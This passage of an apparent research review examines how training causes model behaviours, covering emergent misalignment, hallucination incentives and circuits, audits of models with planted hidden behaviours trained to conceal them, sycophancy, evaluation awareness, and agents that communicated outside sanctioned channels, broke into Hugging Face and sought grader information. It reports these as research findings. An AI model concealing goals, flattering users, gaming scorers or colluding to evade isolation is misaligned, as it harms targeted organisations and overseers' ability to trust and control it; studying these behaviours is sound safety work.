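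Fine-tuning on the unedited documents raised the targeted feature in 21 of 23 cases. But even after the team cleaned up selected documents and paired them with suitable prompts, the human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate rose to 10.4%, and less than 10% of answers were incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model.

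Both the content of the documents and its format therefore mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training on question-and-answer pairs might attach an existing persona to the assistant role, which would explain why the villainous documents had so little effect on their own. The crucial factor might also be the style of text written by a language model, which they could test by asking people to write the same kind of questions and answers.

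### Following examples, weights and time together

Most attribution methods measure the effect of an example on the finished model without recording which parts of the network it changed. *ExPLAIND*, a method from Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, keeps track of both. It uses the fact that the final output of a network equals its initial output plus all the changes made during training:

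$$f_N(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_k \sum_s T_s(x)\,E_s(x_k) - \sum_s T_s(x)\,R_s$$

*T*ₛ(*x*) measures how sensitive the output for *x* was to the weights during step *s*, *E*ₛ(*xₖ*) describes how training example *k* affected the weights at that step, and *R*ₛ describes the effect of weight decay. Each product is a sum over the weights, so researchers can group the contributions by example, by layer or by stage of training.

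Eichin and colleagues applied this to a transformer that learned modular addition by grokking. The breakdown suggested that the middle layers learned a general method and that the layers around them then adjusted to it. To test this, they copied the attention layer and the first linear layer after it from the trained network into a new network with random weights elsewhere. After further training, the new network handled unseen sums within 200 steps, compared with about 1,900 for the original. The result supports a causal role for the middle layers, which the breakdown alone could not establish.

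The method also reproduced changes in the loss of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using 37 saved versions from its training. But Eichin and colleagues say the method is not designed to give causal explanations. In their tests, it predicted the effect of changing the training data about as well as TracIn, an older method that compares gradients. In a study of emergent misalignment, it might show when each example changed the layers that carry a persona vector. Researchers would still have to remove the examples or alter those layers to show that the changes caused the misbehaviour.

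### Gradient spillover as a rival explanation

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment without supposing that the model infers a bad author or adopts a persona. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. An update that strengthens one feature therefore spills over to features that lie close to it:

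$$\text{change along a neighbouring feature} = \delta \cos\alpha$$

Here δ is the change along the feature that training strengthens, and α is the angle between that feature and its neighbour. At 60 degrees, the neighbouring feature changes by half as much. If a feature for insecure code lies close to one for toxic speech, perhaps because the two often occurred together in pretraining text, training on insecure code would also make the model more toxic.

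Vetter and colleagues report that, in this research, data whose features lay closer to toxic ones were more likely to cause misalignment. The account predicts this, but Nadaf notes that Minegishi and colleagues offer their derivation as an intuition and did not measure the gradients. They also assume that the same features describe the model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes the features, distances measured beforehand may not show where the updates went.

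Spillover and inference predict many of the same results. On both accounts, a toxic feature exists before fine-tuning, its activity rises during training, and steering along it changes unrelated answers. Both can also explain why steering at a single layer fails to stop every trait, since the trait might spill over into neighbouring features at several layers, or the model might represent the persona in more than one place.

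The effect of describing insecure code as course material seems to favour the inference account, because the code is the same and only the apparent intention differs. But the description may also change which features are active while the model processes the code. Researchers could use this contrast as evidence against spillover only if they showed that the active features were equally close to toxic ones in both versions.

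Wyse and colleagues propose a third explanation, in which fine-tuning makes the model more likely to follow instructions and to perceive hostile intent in a prompt. If so, misalignment should depend heavily on how people word their questions, and removing a persona direction might reduce misalignment partly by changing how the model interprets those questions.

### What each experiment manipulated

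The table applies the five grades to the claim that fine-tuning caused misalignment through the proposed mediator.

| Research | From training to mediator | From mediator to behaviour | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Compared a fine-tuned model with the original | Steered in both directions | 3 |
| Soligo and colleagues | Built the direction from the difference that training made | Removed it, including from models trained on other data | 3, close to 4 |
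| Chen and colleagues | Measured shifts along vectors chosen by trait | Steered during and after training, with mixed success at single layers | 3, with some evidence for 4 |
| Nadaf | Removed the subspace throughout training | Added it to the original model, and removed it after training | 4, but the narrow behaviour also disappeared |
| Vetter and colleagues | Compared training on good and bad advice | Steered selected and random features | 3, with random controls |
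| Kowal and colleagues | Estimated how examples would affect a vector | Removed data and retrained, without separately changing the vector | 1 |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Measured distances between features, not gradients | Related the distances to misalignment | 1 |

The evidence from Soligo and colleagues falls short of the fourth grade because they removed their direction completely instead of restoring it to its value in the original model. If the original model also used that direction, complete removal would change more than fine-tuning did. Nadaf's experiment has the same problem, but it gets the higher grade because Nadaf removed the subspace throughout training, which tested whether the misalignment could form without it. Su and colleagues have also argued that character explains emergent misalignment better than wrong content does. Nadaf classes their internal evidence as correlational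 because they measured activity along persona vectors without changing it.

A better test of the rival accounts would separately vary how strongly the training examples suggest a malicious author and how close their features lie to toxic ones. Researchers could prepare four sets of examples, one for each combination of high and low levels of the two variables. The sets would need to match in length and difficulty, and the experiment would need several models and random seeds. If the inference account is right, misalignment should increase with the evidence of a malicious author, even when the features are far from toxic ones. If spillover is right, misalignment should increase as the features get closer to toxic ones, even when the examples give an innocent reason for the fault.

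During training, the researchers would record both the gradients and the activity along the persona direction. After training, they would restore that activity to its original value on each prompt, at every relevant layer, and repeat this for other directions that had changed equally. They would also check that the model still had the narrow fault. It may be impossible to suggest a malicious author without activating features close to toxic ones. If so, spillover may be how gradient descent carries out the inference, and the two accounts would describe the same process at different levels.

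## Hallucination explained by incentives and by circuits

Emergent misalignment starts from a dataset that researchers chose, so they already know which training signal to investigate. Confident false answers, by contrast, appear after ordinary training. Researchers have explained them both by how models are trained and by the circuits inside them, mostly in separate work.

### Why base models state false facts

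Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with an easier task, which is to classify a given statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this second task. If *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* is the set of plausible errors, we count the model as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. For any base model, and a training distribution that contains no errors, they prove that

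$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_class is the share of test statements it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution.

The bound holds because each kind of classification mistake has a cost in generation.

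- If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes generate it.
- If the model rejects valid statements and is well calibrated, it gives the rejected statements as a group about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid ones can hold at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because each gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to errors.

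Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model classifies every date as an error. This is wrong only for the true birthday, but the true birthday makes up half of the test statements, so the model misclassifies half of them. The lower bound on its rate of generating errors is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model does generate a wrong date 99.7% of the time.

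A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because the model is badly calibrated, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so gradient descent should correct the imbalance.

Their forecast about birthdays that appear once comes from a version of this bound for facts that follow no pattern. With *N* training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

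$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once, and |*E*_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts the data missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species, about 20% of future catches will probably be new species. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. So the model need not forget the birthdays it read once, and the errors may concern birthdays it never read.

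With *s* at 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the bound implies an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%, so the simple 20% forecast is an approximation for large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate almost as low as the bound.

Other errors depend on what a model can represent. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". It will therefore choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. We can explain this error from the architecture and the objective without identifying a circuit, but the objective alone is not enough.

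The bound applies only to base models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues need a second argument to explain why it often doesn't.

### When guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded this way. Under such grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

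Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability *c* then has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score of answering at a confidence of 0.6. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering |
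|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct figure of 3. It also recommends "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

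The 2026 paper has some evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple fix on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject the fix.

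This is good evidence that leaderboards favour guessing, but it does not show that the scores caused any model to guess. GPT-5-mini abstains often even though its developer faces the same leaderboards, so leaderboard pressure does not always lead to guessing.

The direct reward for guessing a birthday is also tiny. Under the usual scoring, a random date gets an average of 1/365, or about 0.003 points, more than abstaining. Guessing on a question the model gets right half the time adds 0.5 points. If reinforcement learning with such scores teaches a model to invent birthdays, it probably does so mainly by rewarding guesses on easier questions, and the habit then spreads to birthdays. Whether it spreads depends on what the model learned. A model that tracks its confidence on each question could learn to guess only when it has a reasonable chance of being right, while a cruder model might simply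 stop abstaining. We cannot tell from the scoring argument which of these happened.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provided some of the earliest evidence about the mechanism in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that were active almost only on known entities and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to names such as "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to names such as "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

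The researchers steered the chat version of the smaller model as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities, using random features as a control. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player it had declined to discuss without steering. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

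The steering added a vector about twice as large as the model's usual activations, so the extra refusals may not reflect its normal processing. The removal is better evidence because it adds nothing unusual. The effect may work through attention heads that carry facts from a name to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend less to unknown names, and that strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less even to known ones.

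Lindsey and colleagues traced a default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku that depends on similar features and that familiar names suppress. This mechanism can misfire on a name such as Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, if the model recognises the name but lacks the fact that the user wants. Familiarity with a name does not guarantee a correct answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when it answers in Arabic, and that steering its entity features also works on this false answer.

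Not every model refuses by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B answered by default. It refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them about matters after its training cutoff. A search of its sparse autoencoder features found one that produced the opening words of refusals but none that marked invented answers. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly.

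### A circuit for answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this decision in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their questions came from three sets. Some had no definite answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and others lacked a document needed to work it out. They measured each model's preference just before it produced the first token:

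$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

Here *z*_t is the logit of token *t*, *A* is the set of tokens that begin an abstention (such as "I don't know"), and *C* contains all other tokens. If the highest logit is 14 in *C* and 11 in *A*, the margin is 3 and the model will probably answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time.

On average, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model. Still, given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time.

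Nguyen and colleagues searched for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and every MLP sublayer (the other main kind of component in a transformer). They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them, and they counted a component as part of the circuit if its gate resisted this pressure. A median of 5.2% of components qualified. Those they labelled as promoting commitment were mostly in earlier layers, and those they labelled as promoting abstention tended to be in later ones. The researchers conclude that the model builds up a preference for answering, which the later components often fail to overturn.

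The procedure sorts components by how much their effects differ between the two kinds of question, so it does not by itself show the direction of each component's effect. The researchers tested the direction by amplifying the components.

| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify abstention components up to 3 times | 19.7% | 41.5% |
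| Amplify commitment components up to 3 times | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Moderately amplifying the abstention components therefore removes only slightly more false answers than it adds needless refusals. Even with these components at 1,000 times their normal strength, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. By contrast, amplifying the commitment components tenfold almost eliminated needless refusals. At such strengths, the network's normalisation step leaves little except the amplified signal, so the result is better evidence of what that signal does in isolation than of how the model normally decides.

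The removal tests fit the labels less well. Removing the commitment components should make a model abstain more, but switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered the reverse (3.4%). Removing them also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components may therefore do more to help the model tell the two apart than to push it towards answering.

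The margin is also a limited measure because it depends only on the first token. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B strongly towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly, the model nearly always began with words typical of a refusal but refused only about 30% of the time. Forcing it to begin with those words, without changing its activations, had much the same effect. The first token may reliably predict a model's normal behaviour but not its behaviour after an intervention.

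### Bluffing and mistaken familiarity

The comparison with exams suggests that a model registers its uncertainty and guesses anyway. The misfire in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests instead that a familiar name leads the model to treat a question as one it can answer. A penalty for wrong answers should help more in the first case, since the model already has the information it needs to abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues favour something like the first account, because their models contained signals that questions were unanswerable. But these signals separate answerable from unanswerable questions only on average, and may be missing in many of the cases the model got wrong. Their account also doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as the date of Kalai's birthday. The two accounts could each be right about different errors.

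The reward for guessing cannot by itself explain why these models abstained on about a third of the answerable questions, because under that scoring a model should never abstain. Some of those refusals may be sensible if the model did not know the answer, but other training must still have pushed towards abstention. The outcome presumably depends on how the two pressures combine in the network.

### An experiment to connect the accounts

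Nguyen and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues for the claim that training and evaluation tend to reward guessing, but do not compare training regimes themselves, so their results would look the same whether the circuit came from pretraining, from examples of helpful answers, or from rewards for guessing. The results that Kalai and colleagues prove about errors and scores do not depend on any circuit.

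Ferrando and colleagues come closer to linking training to the internal mechanism. Their autoencoders learned features from Gemma's base model, yet these features controlled refusal in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produced a way to recognise names and that later training connected it to refusal. In that later training, Google included examples that encourage refusals, but the researchers did not vary them. The result also concerns training to abstain, not a reward for guessing. Kazei suggests that later training also determines whether a model answers or refuses by default, but this rests on a comparison of models that differ in many other ways. On the five-grade scale for evidence about mediators, all this work reaches at most the second grade, because it tests how the internal variable affects behaviour without a controlled change to the training.

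In the missing experiment, researchers would first teach one base model to abstain occasionally, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that a model sometimes gives. They would then train two copies of it on the same questions, one with no penalty for wrong answers and one with a 3-point penalty, and repeat this with several random seeds. Finally, they would measure the margin, the name features and the commit-abstain circuit in both copies and in the starting model. The penalty might work in at least three ways.

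- It might lower the margin by a similar amount on every question. The model would give fewer false answers but refuse more questions that it could have answered.
- It might strengthen the abstention components only where the model lacks an answer. False answers would fall with few extra refusals.
- It might change the name features, so that a familiar name no longer suppresses refusal unless the model also has the relevant fact.

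The researchers could then copy the affected activity between the two trained models to test whether the difference in guessing depends on it, as in the mediation tests described earlier. If guessing differed but this activity did not, the reward would still be a cause, but it would work through some other part of the network. The researchers should also include kinds of questions that were not in the training, because the three possibilities differ most in how well the new caution would carry over to such questions.

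### What each account is good for

The scoring argument applies to every model evaluated on a benchmark, including those whose weights are secret, so a benchmark designer can use it without examining any model's internals. Similarly, a developer can use the statistical argument to predict which kinds of fact a base model is likely to get wrong. But neither argument is enough to identify which of a model's answers are false.

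For single answers, internal evidence is more useful. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of the circuit's components to decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone and about 69% for a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen components. It also outperformed the margin on two sets of questions it had not seen in training.

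Most of this gain came from avoiding needless refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the tests contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the averages imply, false answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. A stricter threshold would catch more false answers but cause more refusals. The method also requires access to the weights, and researchers have to locate the circuit separately in each model. A developer who retrained a model with a penalty for wrong answers would have to recheck the classifier, because the training might have changed the components the classifier relies on.

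## Tracing a behaviour back to its training cause in audits and deployed models

An investigator who notices odd behaviour in a trained model usually has neither a theorem about its training nor a circuit that explains the behaviour, and has to work back from the behaviour to its cause. We can best judge how well this works when researchers have planted the behaviour themselves and so know its cause.

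### Audits with a planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for auditors to investigate, whereas earlier work provided only a handful. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a mild method or a stronger one that penalised disclosure.

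The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a judge model found the planted behaviour among them.

| Auditor's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues many openings as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the target writes messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
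| Prefilling: the target continues answers whose first words it did not choose | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations that another auditing agent, Petri, held with the target | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to the network's internals. Two of them, text completion and user sampling, come from an earlier auditing study by Marks and colleagues (2025). All three worked well only when another model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. Without those prompts, they did no better than chat.

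Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any kind of target. Internal tools as a group raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations.

These figures depend on the auditor as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but did not help the auditor, which used them too little, could not distinguish useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might learn more from internal evidence. The choice of prompts also mattered. With Petri's summaries, the auditor identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare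 in 37, down from 60.

The benchmark tests whether an auditor can find out what a model does, without requiring it to identify what in the training was responsible. An auditor that guesses "this model flatters users" succeeds whether the model learned to flatter from conversations or from documents. Researchers could test claims about a behaviour's origin by giving the auditor several candidate datasets and asking which of them produced the behaviour. This might be feasible because the two kinds of training left different signs. For example, models trained on documents confessed more readily, even after being trained not to confess.

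### Traces of narrow training

An auditor can sometimes read the subject of the training data from a model's activations. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. They ran each pair on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activity:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h^{\text{after}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{before}}_j(x_i)\right]$$

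Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activity in the middle layer at token *j* of sample $x_i$, and *n* is the number of samples. They used only the first five tokens of each sample.

Even on unrelated text, this average difference in activations contained information about the subject of the fine-tuning. It should be close to zero there if fine-tuning on cake recipes, for example, changed only how a model handles recipes. When the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the activations of a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

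They then gave such results to an investigator based on GPT-5. It identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better. The investigator therefore had internal evidence for a claim about training without access to the training data.

The traces are probably a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a constant shift towards that subject lowers the loss on all of them. Consistent with this, removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although sometimes the model learned the intended lesson less well.

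Companies train their released models on far more varied data, so an investigator may find no such trace in them. The variety of the data may also partly explain the AuditBench results, since the documents all concerned one behaviour, whereas half of the conversations were ordinary. Findings about emergent misalignment call for caution too, because the persona directions that researchers have found in emergently misaligned models may be unusually clear as a result of such narrow training. Six of the 33 models were of this type.

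### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of its released models in unusual detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI concluded that the main source was a reward used to train Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

The investigation began with the finding that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%, after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The timing suggested that the new model was responsible, but not which part of its training, because a new model differs from the last in many ways.

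After the launch of GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread mentions of goblins more evenly. But the nerdy personality also came with an instruction to use language playfully, which could lead the model to mention goblins without any special reward for doing so. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

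OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with the creature outputs tending to score higher in 16. If either kind of output were equally likely to score higher in each dataset, independently of the others, the creature outputs would come out ahead in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time.

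Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison does not show that the word itself raised the scores. Answers containing "goblin" may also have been funnier or more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher for that reason. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, so it also had to explain why goblins appeared without it. It tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. We would expect this pattern if training had made the word more likely regardless of the prompt. Raising a rare word's logit by a fixed amount *b* multiplies its probability *p* by almost the same factor everywhere:

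$$p' \approx e^{b}\,p$$

With *b* = 1.1, for example, the word becomes about three times as common, whether it started at 10 mentions per 1,000 responses or at 0.1. The network might produce this increase by raising the word's probability directly, or by strengthening a feature for whimsical language that is slightly active in most conversations. Another reward or dataset that made goblins more likely in all conditions would produce the same pattern, so the proportional rise is good evidence that the habit was general but weaker evidence about its source.

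OpenAI also suggests a feedback loop, in which developers reuse rewarded outputs containing goblins as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other overused creatures. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. The Nerdy instruction therefore can't be the whole explanation.

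Together, these observations support the claim that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit. Each could be explained another way, but no single alternative explains them all as well as the reward does.

The account does not explain why the creatures were goblins. The first goblins must have come from earlier training, since the reward could only strengthen an existing tendency. It is also unclear why a reward for a nerdy style scored goblins higher than, say, robots. Answering that would require studying whatever computed the reward, not the model trained on it.

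OpenAI did not report a retraining experiment either. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this tested how the personality's instruction affected a finished model. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. If goblins disappear from later models, either change could be responsible. Separating their effects would take four otherwise identical training runs: one with neither change, one with only the reward removed, one with only the data filtered, and one with both changes.

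| | Fine-tuning data with creature words | Fine-tuning data without them |
|---|---|---|
| **With the reward** | Reproduces the original conditions | Tests whether the reward alone creates the habit |
| **Without the reward** | Tests whether the data alone sustain it | Measures how often goblins appear anyway |

OpenAI reported no evidence from inside the network, and did not need any to decide on its remedy. Such evidence would be more useful for predicting side effects. A filter for creature words should be enough if training strengthened only those words, but if it strengthened a general feature for whimsy, the model may have picked up other playful habits that the filter would miss.

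### Flattery in GPT-4o

The claim that a chatbot flatters because users rewarded flattery can be compared with a well-known real case. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, days after releasing it.

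According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding it in check.

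The weights given to different rewards can matter as much as what each reward favours. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main reward is weighted 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. Training now favours flattery, although neither reward scores the answers differently. "The model flatters because users rewarded flattery" would then be true but incomplete, because training favoured the frank answer when the same ratings had a lower weight.

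The comparison between the update and the version it replaced is good evidence that something in the update made the model more sycophantic. An overview from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the sycophancy to changes in post-training, and that general claim is well supported. The evidence that any particular change was responsible is much weaker. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually, but it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so those results are little help in judging how each change affected it. To measure how three changes interact, OpenAI would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and test each for sycophancy.

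The case also shows that reasoning from the training can sometimes predict a problem better than the available behavioural tests do. OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. User trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so the trial shared a bias with the reward. Someone who noticed that people tend to approve of agreeable answers could have predicted the problem from the training signal alone.

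OpenAI reported no internal evidence in this case either. Persona vectors, a later technique, might have helped by flagging training data likely to make a model more sycophantic. They would not have replaced the eight training runs, because a shift along a sycophancy vector would not by itself show which change caused it.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have also begun to publish internal evidence in system cards, which describe the safety tests on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include alignment tests based on mechanistic interpretability. Part of this work concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make behavioural tests misleading.

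Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model voiced suspicions that it was being tested about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Anthropic also found that the model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. The goblin and sycophancy investigations lacked this kind of evidence about how training changed the inside of the network.

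This evidence does not identify which part of training strengthened these representations. Many kinds of data and reward shape a model between an early version and the final one, and any of them might be responsible. The model might have learned to recognise tests from training tasks that resembled them, or it might have become better at noticing anything artificial. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by training a version without the tasks that look like tests.

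The card also describes experiments that inhibited the model's representations of evaluation awareness and then measured its behaviour in longer audits and in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave. Together with the training comparison, these experiments provide evidence about both how training affects the representations and how the representations affect behaviour. However, the evidence about training comes from a before-and-after comparison rather than a controlled change to a training signal.

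Anthropic's later card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. The model also voiced this awareness significantly more than its predecessors did, but the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. If these findings are right, a model can represent that it is being tested without acting very differently, so a probe that detects this awareness is not enough to discredit the test. The findings concern the finished model and do not establish the training cause.

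In another card, Anthropic started from a behaviour. A model had left out concerning information in a few alignment evaluations, so the company monitored the model's internal features to investigate. The card also discusses how the model's representations conflate roleplay with deception. This makes it difficult to infer a motive from a single feature, because the same activity could mean that the model is deceiving someone or playing a part.

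### The motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to examine what the agents were trying to achieve (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the investigation found that roughly 1,200 had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

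METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information about the automated scorer that would grade their tasks, rather than answers to steal. Most of its evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written chains of thought. METR had a language model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

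| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task concerned | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

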